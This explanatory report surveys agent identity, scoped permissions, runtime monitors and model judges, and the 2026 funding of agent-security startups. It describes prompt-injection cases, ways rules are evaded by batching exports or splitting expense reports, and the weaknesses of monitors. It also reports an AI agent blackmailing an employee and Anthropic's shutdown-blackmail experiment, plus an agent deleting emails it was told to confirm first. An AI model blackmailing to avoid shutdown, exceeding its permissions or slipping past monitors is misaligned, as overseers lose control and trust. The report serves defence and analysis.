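Workload identity removes the need for a stored password. A workload is a running program, and the best-established standard for identifying one is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. When the agent's program starts, it requests a credential from an identity service. The service checks details of the program, such as which machine it is running on and which software image it came from, against what the company has registered. If they match, the service issues a short-lived certificate or token in the agent's name. Someone who copies the program's files to another machine gets no lasting secret from them, and the copy should fail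 the check.

The method also works when a company runs thousands of copies of one agent at the same time, because each copy can get its own credential without anyone enrolling it by hand.

Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for production but note that it authenticates "the container and not the content". An agent that has just read an attacker's instructions still gets its certificate because it is the same program on the same machine. Tokens and policies must still determine what the agent may do. SPIFFE also suits servers better than laptops, where a coding agent that runs inside a developer's own account looks much like any other program the developer has started. NIST warns that such local agents are hard to keep in a central register.

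### Access for one task or one action

An agent can have a permanent identity without having permanent access. Under just-in-time access, the company grants a permission when a task starts and withdraws it when the task ends. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) recommends that companies aim for "zero standing privilege", where an agent has no access between tasks.

Short-lived tokens are harder to use for slow tasks. If Ruth can't find her hotel bill until Thursday, a fifteen-minute token will expire before the agent can finish her expense report. The token exchange standard allows the server to also issue a refresh token, which the agent can trade for new access while Ruth is away, but then the agent holds a long-lived credential again. For an expense report, it would be safer to end the task and start another on Thursday.

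Scopes also describe a task's needs imprecisely. Ruth's agent might need to read her trip dates from her calendar and write to the finance system. If it requests one token for both systems with the scopes "read" and "write", both scopes apply to both systems, so it can also write to her calendar and read finance records, which the task doesn't require. Using a separate token for each system would avoid this.

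Even the right scope may not limit the amount. NIST cites an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets an agent request one detailed permission, such as creating a draft of up to 600 dollars for the Chicago trip. Another specification, AuthZEN, gives systems a standard way to request decisions from a separate policy service, so the finance system could request one for each entry as it arrives. Together they could close much of the gap left by controls that don't check the details of a request.

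Narrower permissions also create work. Somebody has to decide that 600 dollars is the right limit for Chicago, and if it is too low, the agent will keep asking Ruth for more until she approves requests without reading them. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains one of the main sign-in standards, told NIST that users and agents expect fine-grained control from identity systems that are still maturing.

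### What companies do now

Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. These figures are less reliable than their precision suggests, because the paper repeats them from an earlier publication without stating how many organizations answered, who they were or who paid for the survey. The paper implies that the rest, which would be 32.5%, lend agents a person's credentials. That subtraction is valid only if each organization gave a single answer, and a large company probably uses all three methods in different departments.

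The same paper says that non-human identities outnumber human ones by 144 to 1, based on an analysis of 27 million non-human identities. This figure is also secondhand, and the paper gives neither the analysis's sponsor nor the number of companies covered. If the ratio applies to all 27 million, the analysis covered about 187,500 people, and a few companies with very large computer systems could account for most of the total. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite 144 to 1 as an upper figure and elsewhere use "more than 80 to 1", both from other publications.

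Both ratios count software identities of every kind, not just AI agents, and they are poor measures of danger. If a company replaced one key shared by 50 programs with a separate short-lived identity for each, its ratio would rise even though its systems would be safer. A high ratio is therefore more useful to startups such as Oasis and Permiso, which sell tools for managing these identities, than to someone assessing risk.

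Opsin (2026), a startup that sells agent security, published its own figures when it announced $21 million in funding in October. It classed some of the agents' tools as "misaligned" and reported that 93% of these could do anything in the systems behind them. Only 1 in 200 needed a person's approval before acting. The data came from Opsin's customers, of which it has nearly 20, and the announcement doesn't give the number of agents or tools.

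Opsin doesn't define "misaligned", but it presumably means tools that don't fit the agent's purpose. If so, the 93% describes only tools that Opsin had already identified as problems, and the share among all tools could be much lower. The figure is still worrying for those customers, since a tool the agent doesn't need should have no access at all.

Guda and colleagues provide better evidence, though only from the one deployment they worked on. The institution's identity software had no procedure for limiting a credential to one agent's task, so staff used service accounts with far more access than any task required. Access reviews then found permissions that nobody could justify, because the reviews were designed for employees with job descriptions. NIST likewise reported in its August post, based on public comments on its concept paper, that lending agents personal and company credentials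 quickly became common. The direction of the survey figures is therefore believable, even though the percentages are not reliable.

### NIST's work since February

In January 2026, NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. In February its Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published the concept paper on agent identity.

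Booth and colleagues proposed testing existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, on agents that companies run for themselves. They suggested tests in security, software development and everyday office work, such as filing an expense report. They left out agents from untrusted outside sources, which are harder because the company controls neither the agent nor its credentials.

Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said the paper drew about 650 replies by email, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He also said that NIST normally starts this kind of project when standards are much more mature. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and widened its plans to include agents that consumers use.

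On 27 October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary access that the company can withdraw. People should intervene when more is at stake, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The tenets also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it tries to do. In Ruth's case, that means the finance system enforces the limit, whatever the model tries to do.

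NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet these principles. It still has to run its demonstrations and write the practice guide, which will include example systems that a company could copy. Galluzzo (2026) still described the NCCoE project as "planned" in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the abstract for a talk on 10 November. A company that deploys agents in December 2026 therefore has a list of aims from NIST but no tested design. Readers looking for the documents may need to search for "SI", because a September executive order made federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

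NIST and two other American agencies have also issued ten voluntary practices for AI developers to follow after their agents bypass controls during training or testing (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

Specialists disagree about whether this gradual approach will be enough. Otsuka and colleagues argue that extending systems built for people won't work and that agent identity must be designed from first principles. Galluzzo told the conference that the respondents were divided, but that more of them favoured building on existing standards. The expense report example supports the majority view as long as Ruth, the agents and the finance system all belong to one company, because a single authorization server can then record every step. Otsuka and colleagues have a stronger case when a chain crosses several companies, each with its own server and rules.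 They find no deployed standard for verifying such a chain.

### A permitted action that nobody wanted

Ruth's agent could pass every check described here and still get her report wrong. It might enter the hotel bill twice, or list a family dinner as a client meeting because the restaurant was near the client's office. It might also follow hidden instructions in a receipt to add a 200-dollar tip. In each case the token is genuine, unexpired and narrow, and it permits the agent to create the draft.

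Kurtz and Krawiecka also warn that several permitted steps can add up to a result that nobody approved. If the agent may split a report in two and managers review only reports above 500 dollars, it could avoid review of an 800-dollar claim without breaking a rule.

The usual argument for narrow permissions is that they limit the damage an agent can do. SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, argues that even if an attacker takes over an agent's reasoning through prompt injection, the limits on its access restrict what it can do. The personal submission *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* reports that in February 2026 an agent belonging to Meta's director of AI alignment deleted hundreds of her emails, although she had told it to confirm before acting. A token that allowed the agent to read and sort mail but not delete it would have prevented the loss, however the agent interpreted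 her instruction.

The reply is right about a single token, and a company can often calculate the cap. With a 600-dollar limit and permission only to draft, the worst that one of Ruth's tokens can do in the finance system is produce a bad 600-dollar draft, which her manager may still catch. But the cap applies to each token separately. If the same agent serves 2,000 employees and wrongly adds a 40-dollar taxi ride to every report, the company could lose 80,000 dollars without any single report looking odd. The company would also need a limit on the agent's total across all employees.

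An agent's permissions also can't be narrower than its job requires. An expense agent needs little access, so the company can keep the possible loss small. An agent that repairs live databases has to be able to change them, and the permissions it needs for a repair may also let it ruin the data. The company therefore also needs to check each change before that agent makes it.

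## Watching and blocking agents while they work

Runtime enforcement products check whether an agent's action fits its task. Zenity, which sells one, cites PocketOS as evidence that "Allowed is not the same as aligned". An agent can indeed have valid permission for an action that doesn't fit its task, but it is less clear that a product can judge this reliably, thousands of times a day.

### One export, step by step

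Suppose a marketing manager asks an agent to invite the company's Denver customers to an event. The company has 12,000 customers, 400 of them in Denver. The agent proposes to export the whole customer list and upload it to the firm that mails the invitations. It has permission to export records, and the mailing firm is an approved supplier, so ordinary access controls would allow it.

A runtime product first has to capture the request and hold it until it is allowed or blocked. The product receives the name of the tool, the details of the request (for example, every customer and every field) and the destination. In the system that Oswal and Cadeddu describe, the agent's program sends each proposed action to a central service and waits. The service takes the agent's identity from the connection and ignores anything the agent writes about its own identity. It also checks a kill switch each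 time, so an administrator can stop an agent at its next action without waiting for its credential to expire.

The product then needs context, because nothing about the export looks wrong by itself. Tallam lists four inputs: the chain of people and agents behind the request, the agent's current plan, the state of the session, and earlier decisions. Here the useful facts are that the manager asked only about Denver, that the records include contract values, and perhaps that the agent has just read an email from a stranger. According to SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding to build the security layer* (2026), Zenity's platform identifies the business purpose of each agent and monitors its actions against company policy. Because marketing agents do export customer lists, the product needs the purpose of this particular task as well as the agent's general purpose.

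Gathering context creates a privacy risk. ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for the open-source agent OpenClaw, warns that Capsule's ClawGuard may log task details or send them to the company that runs the model. A product that inspected the exported file itself would receive a second copy of the customer list.

Next, the product compares the request with the company's policy. One rule might require approval for sending more than 1,000 customer records outside the company. Another might depend on the agent's earlier steps, for example by banning messages to outsiders once the agent has read a confidential contract.

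Tallam's design offers more useful options than just allowing or blocking an action. It can pause the action, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back what the agent has done. Modifying the request suits the Denver export, because a filter on the city would reduce it to the 400 customers the manager wanted. The agent then carries on as if it had proposed the modified version, so a badly chosen filter could leave people out without anyone noticing. Rolling back wouldn't help here, because the company can't recall a list that has already been sent out.

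Finally, the product logs the request, the rule and the verdict somewhere the agent can't change them. Both architecture papers use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, so altering or removing an entry breaks the chain. Tallam tested this 2,000 times by deleting one entry at random, and the chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions. It couldn't reveal the loss of the last entry, because no later entry refers to it. Regularly signing a record of the newest entry raised detection to 100%.

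### Where the product sits

How much of this a product can do depends on where the company installs it.

| Position | What it can see of the export | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network gateway that agent traffic passes through | The prompt, the reply, and requests sent through it | Actions that take another route, such as a script on the same machine |
| Sidecar, a separate component beside the agent's program | Prompts, calls to other software and database access | Agents that run on a software vendor's servers, where the company can't install anything |
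| Hook, a call-out in the agent's software before it uses a tool | The tool's name and the details of the request | What the tool does once it starts, and tools the hook doesn't cover |
| Sensor on an employee's device | Files, commands and connections on that device | Agents on servers or inside web applications |
| Browser extension | What the employee types into a web-based agent and what comes back | Work the agent does in the background |
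| The agent platform's own interface | Whatever the platform's maker chooses to pass on | Everything else, including agents on other platforms |

Vendors argue for putting controls where their own products sit. Rein Security's *Rein Enables The Next Wave of Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) promotes a sidecar and stresses that it needs no gateway. In ONUG's *Securing Enterprise AI in Real Time* (2026), the description of a Rein demonstration says gateways filter prompts and responses but don't cover what the agent executes inside company systems. That is true of a gateway between the agent and its model, but a gateway in front of the customer database would also see the export.

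Traefik, which sells gateways, argues instead that controls should sit outside the software that runs the agent. Its example is an attack through LiteLLM, a software package that connects programs to models. Oswal and Cadeddu partly agree, because a check inside the agent's own process can fail along with the agent, and the same team maintains both under the same deadlines. This objection applies less to a sidecar, which is separate from that process, although an attacker who controlled the whole machine might still be able to disable it.

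A small open-source tool, *agent-guard*, shows how a hook works. Before Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses a tool, it sends the tool's name and the details of the call to agent-guard. Agent-guard logs them, checks file locations against a list of permitted folders, and inspects the text of any command. It could miss an export of the customer list if the agent runs a script to do it, because the command may contain little more than the script's name. A sidecar that monitors database access could detect the export.

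Capsule's commercial product covers agents in Copilot Studio, Agentforce and ServiceNow without a proxy, gateway or browser extension, according to Help Net Security. That suggests it relies on interfaces those platforms provide. If so, platform owners such as Microsoft and Salesforce decide what data the product receives and whether it can block an action or only detect it afterward.

No single monitoring position covers a whole company. Evoke Security (2026), another startup, uses a device sensor for agents on employees' computers, a browser extension for agents in web applications, and a developer kit and proxy for agents the customer runs in production.

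The company also has to decide what happens when the check fails. agent-guard lets the action proceed, as does *OpenClaw security guard plugin*, which waits only 200 milliseconds for its risk service to answer. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses the action, so an outage in the checking service stops every agent that depends on it. They consider this the right choice for a security control, and it is when the control protects a customer list. If an agent only looks up opening hours, a company could reasonably let the action proceed.

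### Fixed rules and model judges

A fixed rule is fast and gives the same answer to the same request, and staff can read and test it. Tallam's policy engine took 5 to 15 microseconds on average to apply 32 rules, not counting the time a real system needs to carry out the decision. One rule in *CloneGuard*, an open-source hook tool, had a reported false alarm rate of 0.0024% over 208,127 recorded coding sessions, or about five sessions. That figure comes from the tool's own developer and doesn't show how much real harm the rule would catch.

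Rules catch only the behavior they describe. An agent that happens to work in batches of 900 records could send out the whole customer list in 14 batches without exceeding a limit of 1,000. Tallam would instead require approval whenever an agent uses a given capability. If that capability is sending customer data outside the company, every batch needs approval, whatever its size and whichever tool sends it. Somebody still has to identify every tool that can send this data.

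A rule can also be too loose. NemoClaw, a security add-on for OpenClaw, lets the agent connect to a list of permitted destinations and requires a person's approval for any other, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). This keeps approvals rare, but the default list includes Telegram and GitHub, and the agent could use either to send a customer list to a stranger.

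The alternative is a model judge, a second language model that decides whether a proposed action is safe or fits the task. Before each tool call, Capsule Security's *ClawGuard* sends such a judge the proposed call and up to 2,000 words of the conversation, and blocks the call if the judge rates the risk high or critical. The judge could detect that the manager asked about Denver but the agent is trying to export data on everyone, even if nobody had written a rule about cities.

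A judge's decisions are harder to predict and may differ for two identical requests. A judge is also slower. GuardClaw's *Monitoring AI agents in real-time* reports about two seconds per analysis for its open-source judge, which would add 100 seconds to a task with 50 tool calls. ClawGuard's default time limit for its judge is 15 seconds.

A judge can only use the context it receives. ClawGuard keeps only the most recent part of a long conversation, so the manager's mention of Denver may be gone by the time the agent proposes the export. It also omits system messages, where companies usually put an agent's standing instructions.

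The same misleading text can reach both the agent and the judge. If a stranger's email claims that the finance director has approved a full export, and the agent repeats this in the conversation, the claim may mislead the judge too. The judge still helps, because the attacker has to fool both, and the judge has no task of its own to finish. The benefit shrinks if both run on the same underlying model. A company could show the judge only the manager's request and the proposed action, which would keep out most of the stranger's text. But the judge would then also miss legitimate changes, such as a later message from the events team that extends the invitation to everyone.

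Rein uses a learned baseline. *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Rein's sidecar records how each agent normally behaves. Arcjet, a competitor that favours explicit rules, says Rein blocks departures from that pattern. If the marketing agent usually exports a few hundred records, an export of 12,000 would stand out, but so would the company's first legitimate mailing to all its customers. The baseline would also miss an agent that had always exported too much, because that behaviour would look normal.

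Products can combine these methods. ClawHub's *OpenClaw Guardian* describes an add-on that uses a list of rules to select high-impact calls, then asks a model several times whether the user intended the action. Only the selected calls are delayed. However, a model that judges the same text several times is likely to repeat the same mistake, and ClawHub advises users to keep their other safeguards.

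### What 99% detection would mean in practice

When Mint Security (2026) announced itself on 1 December, it claimed that its model detects 99% of serious threats and escalates fewer than 10% of routine actions for further review. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. The model would catch nearly all 10, but it could also escalate up to about 10,000 harmless actions. In that case, only about one in 1,000 escalated actions would be harmful.

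In general, if *N* is the number of actions, *h* the number that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions detected and *f* the share of harmless actions escalated, then

share of escalations that are real = *dh* / (*dh* + *f*(*N* − *h*))

With Mint's figures, the share of escalations that are real is 9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999), or roughly 0.1%. Perfect detection would add only one catch every ten days and barely change this share. The false alarm rate, *f*, matters far more. For half of the escalations to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 0.01%, a thousandth of Mint's upper limit.

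"Fewer than 10%" is only an upper limit, and at 1%, about one escalation in 100 would be real. But the estimate of 10 harmful actions a day may be too high. RegTech Analyst's *Tenet Security raises $6m to guard enterprise AI agents* reports the startup's claim that it blocked more than ten attempted attacks over six months at a customer whose use grew to more than twenty agents. If harmful actions are that rare, false alarms outnumber them by even more.

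Mint hasn't said how it measured either figure, how many threats it used, or what it counts as "serious" or "routine". If it tried 100 threats and caught 99, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 95%. The same press release contains two conflicting sets of figures for another Mint finding, how often blocked agents look for a workaround.

Lakera's *AI Agent Security*, a data sheet from another vendor, claims 99.8% detection accuracy, less than 0.5% false positives and an average delay under 40 milliseconds. If the false positive rate held for the same 100,000 actions, the product would raise up to 500 false alarms a day, a much more manageable number, and about one alert in 50 would be real. The accuracy figure is less useful if it means the share of all verdicts that are correct, because a product that never raised an alarm would score 99.99% by being right about 99,990 of the 100,000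 actions.

### Who reviews the escalations

Mint doesn't say whether people or software carry out the further review. It calls its fast model "System 1", psychologists' term for quick, intuitive thinking, which hints at a slower model behind it. If people do the review, 10,000 escalations a day at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours, the work of more than ten full-time staff.

Suppose instead that a second model clears 99% of the false alarms and passes on 90% of the harmful actions it receives. That leaves about 100 false alarms and 9 harmful actions, so one alert in 12 is real, and one person could review them all in under an hour. But roughly one more harmful action would be missed each day. Only the tenth of actions that are escalated would have to wait for the slower model.

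Clearing 99% of the false alarms is optimistic, though, because the first model has already dealt with the easy cases. If the second model cleared 90%, about 1,000 false alarms would remain and only about one escalation in 110 would be real. The second model also can't catch anything the first failed to escalate.

Human approval of every action is unworkable because it takes too much time. At 10 seconds each, 100,000 approvals take about 278 hours, or a full day's work for 35 people. They would see 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one, which would train them to approve by reflex, a habit NIST warns about. Tallam warns that requests without enough context reduce approval to "rubber-stamping". An approver who sees only "Send customer list to mailing firm?" cannot tell that the list is 30 times too long. People can also make the wrong decision after a closer look. In June, OpenAI's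 staff investigated a genuine alert and let the test run continue.

Human reviewers are more useful if the company selects actions for them to review by consequence. Suppose only 200 of the day's actions send customer data outside the company, and all 10 harmful actions are among them. A person who reviewed all 200 would find that one in 20 was harmful, without needing a model to detect them. This works only if the rules cover every route by which data can leave. Tallam proposes measuring the escalation rate against a target range rather than simply minimising it, because too few escalations mean that risky actions go ahead unseen.

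### What a complete system would need

Most products act when the agent calls a tool, because nearly all agent software allows a check there. Tallam wants checks at seven points, from the forming of a plan to the final log entry. A check on the plan could stop the Denver export before the agent reads any customer records. At the tool call, the product has less information about the reason for the export. But few agent programs give outside software access to the plan, and no security vendor can fix that alone.

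Oswal and Cadeddu divide the work into five parts: finding agents, proving their identity, deciding on their actions, keeping a record that outsiders can verify, and checking what each agent is made of. The last part covers changes that the other four would miss. For example, if somebody alters a tool's description, the agent may choose different actions, even though its identity is still correct and every action it requests may be permitted.

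Their system also refuses any type of action the company hasn't defined and lists it for an administrator to consider. Each type appears only once, so that an agent that retries constantly doesn't fill the list. They accept that simpler checks inside the agent's process are enough when its actions are few and fixed, it works within one company's systems, and nobody outside the company needs proof of what it did.

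Neither paper tested a complete system. In Tallam's simulation, an agent read a confidential document and then tried to send a message outside, and the policy engine narrowed its permissions as designed. This shows that the code follows its specification, but not that it would stop attacks on a real agent. Oswal and Cadeddu's system is in a few private pilots, but it doesn't yet include the check on what an agent is made of, and nothing runs the code they wrote to scan for unknown agents.

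### Whether the products work

There is no known independent evaluation of Mint's, Rein's, Capsule's or Zenity's product, so the evidence for them comes from the companies' own reports. Zenity points out that the research firm Gartner named it the "Company to Beat" in AI agent governance, but that ranking does not measure its product's detection rate.

Rein's best example is an attack on an unnamed global company. The Paypers' *Rein Security secures USD 25 mln Series A* reports that the company's onboarding agent opened a PDF with hidden instructions to act outside its role, and that Rein detected and blocked the action. The report doesn't identify the action or say whether the agent's permissions would have stopped it anyway. One success also doesn't show how many attacks Rein missed or how many legitimate actions it blocked.

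Rein also says it protects thousands of agents carrying out millions of actions. Market Business News notes that this is the company's own figure, not an independent assessment of how many incidents the product prevents. A customer's endorsement is slightly better evidence. In Rein Security (2026), the company's January launch announcement, the security chief of the insurer Lemonade said that when Rein reports a deviation, "it's real". But Rein mainly sold protection for ordinary applications at the time, and their behaviour is easier to predict than an agent's. Its claim of less than a millisecond's delay comes from the same announcement.

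Tallam outlines a fair test in which researchers would run the same tasks and attacks against several kinds of control, including ordinary access rules and content filters. They would measure how many attacks each control stops, how many legitimate actions it refuses, what share it escalates and how much delay it adds. AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test CaMeL, could supply the first 97 tasks and 629 security tests. The comparison needs ordinary access rules because a product may add little where permissions are already narrow. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, advises companies to enforce permissions in the systems that receive requests, and Market Business News stresses that monitoring doesn't replace those controls.

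A buyer can run a smaller test by letting the product watch without blocking for a few weeks and counting the actions it would have escalated. During that time, staff could plant a known number of forbidden exports of invented customer records. They should keep planting them after the product goes live, because a lack of alerts can mean that a check is broken. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that a component meant to verify their log checked nothing for fifty days while its status showed as ready.

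## Why investors backed WitnessAI, Zenity and their rivals

WitnessAI, whose software monitors how employees and agents use AI, announced a $58 million funding round on 13 January 2026. The round was led by Sound Ventures, an investment firm co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher. The backers mainly argued that companies want to use AI but hesitate because they can't control it, so they will pay for a product that lets them go ahead. WitnessAI (2026) quoted Kutcher as saying that "tech doubt", not outdated technology, is the primary barrier to adoption.

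Qualcomm and Samsung, which make chips and phones, also invested through their venture arms. Both expect AI on such devices to need security controls. Fin Capital, which invested from a fund tied to the Japanese bank SMBC, expects financial companies to buy early. Nicole Perlroth, whose firm Silver Buckshot Ventures took part, told Axios that without safe ways to use agents, companies should expect data loss "on a scale we've never seen". The round brought WitnessAI's total funding to over $85 million, according to SecurityWeek's *WitnessAI Raises $58 Million for AI Security Platform*.

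### The blackmail story

Barmak Meftah, co-founder of the venture firm Ballistic Ventures, argued for the round with a story about an AI agent. He told it on TechCrunch's *Equity podcast* (2026), where he appeared with WitnessAI's chief executive, Rick Caccia, the day after the announcement. He said that an employee at a company had tried to stop the agent from doing what it was trained to do, and that the agent searched the employee's inbox, found inappropriate emails and threatened to forward them to the board of directors.

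Meftah described this as a real event, but he didn't name the company or the model, and nobody has published a log or a statement from anyone involved. It is also unclear whether he heard about it from the employee, from the company or through a chain of other people.

His firm, Ballistic, has a financial interest in the answer. It helped to set up WitnessAI and co-led its funding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WitnessAI Raises $58M* (2026), which got its information from WitnessAI. Ballistic and Google Ventures led the $27.5 million round of May 2024. WitnessAI's January announcement doesn't list Ballistic among the new investors, but a higher price for the company would presumably make Ballistic's existing shares worth more.

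The story also closely resembles an experiment in *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic had published seven months earlier, in June 2025. The researchers gave models access to an invented company's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and several other companies' models did so at similar rates. In one well-known reply, the model warned the executive that the board and others would receive the evidence. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect itself, and it said it knew of no such case in real use.

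Meftah's story resembles Anthropic's experiment, either because a similar incident happened or because the story is a garbled retelling of the experiment. If models blackmail people in a simulation, one could do so in an office if it had access to someone's mailbox. But a garbled retelling would also include the inbox, the embarrassing emails and the board. Without more detail, the story is an unverified anecdote from an interested party, and an investor could learn more from Anthropic's experiment, which has published methods.

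### The main rounds of 2026

Investors went on to put larger sums into WitnessAI's competitors.

| Company | Date | Amount | Lead investors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WitnessAI | 13 January | $58 million | Sound Ventures | Monitors and controls how employees and agents use AI |
| JetStream | 3 March | $34 million | Redpoint Ventures | Maps each agent's activity, data, tools and costs |
| Straiker | 29 June | $64 million | Marathon, Citi Ventures, Illuminate Financial, Workday Ventures | Finds agents, attacks them in tests and blocks threats as they run |
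| Zenity | 3 August | $125 million | Norwest | Checks each agent's actions against its purpose and company policy |
| AIR | About August | $50 million | Sequoia Capital, Greenoaks | Screens agents' add-ons and blocks malicious instructions |
| Rein | By mid-October | $25 million | Glilot Capital, Sienna Venture Capital | Watches what agents execute and blocks harmful actions |
| Mint | 1 December | $35 million | Accel, Dell Technologies Capital, Picture Capital (no lead named) | Uses its own AI models to judge agents' actions |

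These seven rounds add up to $391 million. Axios cited an estimate by the data company PitchBook that agent security companies raised nearly $250 million in 2025, up to 15 December, across almost two dozen deals. PitchBook might not put all seven companies in that category, since some also sell controls for chatbots. But the table omits other large rounds, such as Neo's $100 million (Gerut, 2026) and Runlayer's $30 million (Fortune, 2026), so investment has clearly grown.

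Several of the rounds were also large for their stage. A seed round is usually a startup's first substantial outside money, and a Series A is the next round. The median American Series A across all industries was $17.4 million in the first three quarters of 2026, according to *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026). Straiker's Series A was nearly four times that median, and JetStream's seed round was about twice that median.

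Zorz's main figures come from DataTribe, a venture firm that specialises in young security companies. In the third quarter of 2026, AI security accounted for more than a third of American cybersecurity seed deals, and most of those companies were working on agents. Agent security alone must therefore have made up more than a sixth. These shares are based on the number of deals, so a company that raised $2 million counts as much as one that raised $34 million.

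The number of cybersecurity seed deals fell slightly in the same quarter, while seed deals in the wider market reached their highest level in about three years. Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026) had already reported a fall for the spring, so this was the second in a row. DataTribe acknowledges that this may be ordinary variation. But the money for agent security doesn't seem to be part of a general rush into security startups.

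### Why companies might pay

Companies are deploying more agents, and they may want to monitor each one. Straiker cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that companies will have more than a billion agents by 2029, 40 times the number in 2025, which implies about 25 million that year. When Zenity announced its funding round, it claimed that the era of a billion agents "has begun", roughly three years ahead of IDC's date.

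The share of companies that use agents seriously is a better guide to security spending than the number of agents, because one employee can start dozens of agents in a morning without changing her company's security budget. In January, Axios cited a McKinsey survey in which about one in four respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents. McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, put the figure at 40% among companies with revenue above $1 billion, up from 27% a year earlier. That is fast growth, but most large companies are still not scaling up agents.

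Kutcher's argument is about the companies that are holding back. If a bank has postponed a project worth $10 million a year because its security staff won't approve it, a $300,000 product that changes their minds looks cheap, regardless of which attacks it stops. JetStream's founders make a similar argument. Raj Rajamani, the chief executive, calls AI adoption "a trust challenge" in an interview for *CrowdStrike and SentinelOne veterans raise $34M to tackle enterprise AI’s governance gap* (Nolan, 2026).

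A named customer, McAfee, supports this. McAfee, itself a security company, said in Mint Security's announcement that Mint had helped it extend Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, from a few dozen employees to the whole company. That expansion is better evidence than a survey about fears, although vendors choose which customers to quote and McAfee might have expanded anyway.

Investors hear both that agents are spreading uncontrollably and that fear is slowing their adoption. Both can be true, since employees may install agents on their own while their company's official project waits for approval. But together the claims are hard to disprove, because either fast or slow adoption can serve as a reason to invest.

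Incidents help a security chief justify a purchase. Nolan's article on JetStream opens with OpenClaw, which went viral in February; researchers then found more than 30,000 copies exposed on the internet. Straiker used the Instagram takeovers in the same way. A frightening incident can persuade a company to buy a product even if that product would not have prevented it. At PocketOS, a token with narrower permissions and a separate backup would have helped more than most of these products. Investors who care only about sales may not mind, at least until customers' contracts come up for renewal.

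### Compliance as a reason to buy

A company that must prove to a regulator what its agents did has a reason to buy monitoring even if it has never had an incident. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, and whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its job. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A customer service agent that processes refunds mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules, unless it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. An agent that matches invoices is in a similar position.

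Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic task is to make a full inventory of an agent's outside actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Vendors of discovery products claim to produce much of this inventory. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. That would give the agent's maker a strong reason to record what it does.

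The EU has since made this less urgent by postponing the high-risk duties in its "Omnibus" amendments, which came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. A company with a tight budget can delay buying until then. Large banks might not wait, because older rules also apply to them.

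Banks often take part in these rounds. Citi Ventures co-led Straiker's round, and in the interview *Securing enterprise agents* its director Jelena Zec describes the investment as a way to understand the threats and help shape companies' defences. Straiker's chief executive, Ankur Shah, says in the same interview that financial companies make demanding customers because they need strong governance and explainability. Such an investor gains more than a possible profit, so its investment is weaker evidence that the startup will be profitable.

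Regulation looks like a modest source of revenue on the available numbers. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) predicts that AI rules will reach 75% of the world's economies by 2030 and drive $1 billion in total compliance spending. Gartner separately expects companies to spend $16 billion on securing AI in 2030. If the two figures are comparable, compliance would account for about 6% of that spending.

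### Founders' records and the prospect of a sale

AIR was about six months old when it raised its $50 million. Under30CEO, a site for young entrepreneurs, argues that investors were backing the two founders, former military cyber operators, more than any theory about agents. This is plausible, because investors have little else to judge in a company that young.

The other startups emphasise their founders too. Shah ran Prisma Cloud, a large cloud security business at Palo Alto Networks, and his co-founder Sreenath Kurupati had sold a fraud detection company to Akamai. JetStream's four founders came from CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Cohesity, and the company's investors include the chief executives of CrowdStrike and Wiz, two of the best-known security companies. Mint's backers include founders of Wiz, Armis and Cyera.

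Repeat founders know how security departments buy, and they can get a meeting with a bank that would ignore an unknown startup. They also know the companies that might acquire theirs. Their records are weaker evidence that a product can distinguish harmful agent actions from harmless ones, which nobody had done at scale when they built their earlier businesses.

Investors can profit from a startup that hasn't succeeded on its own if a larger company buys it. In a March essay, the venture firm Cowboy Ventures (2026) described how large security companies bought a first generation of AI security startups in 2024 and 2025. Most of those startups had well below $10 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of their current subscriptions. The firm thinks the purchases were driven more by strategic positioning than by proven adoption. That is encouraging for investors in 2026, because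 a buyer worried about falling behind may pay well for a small business. It also means a high sale price wouldn't show that customers wanted the product.

### From $8 billion to $1.2 trillion

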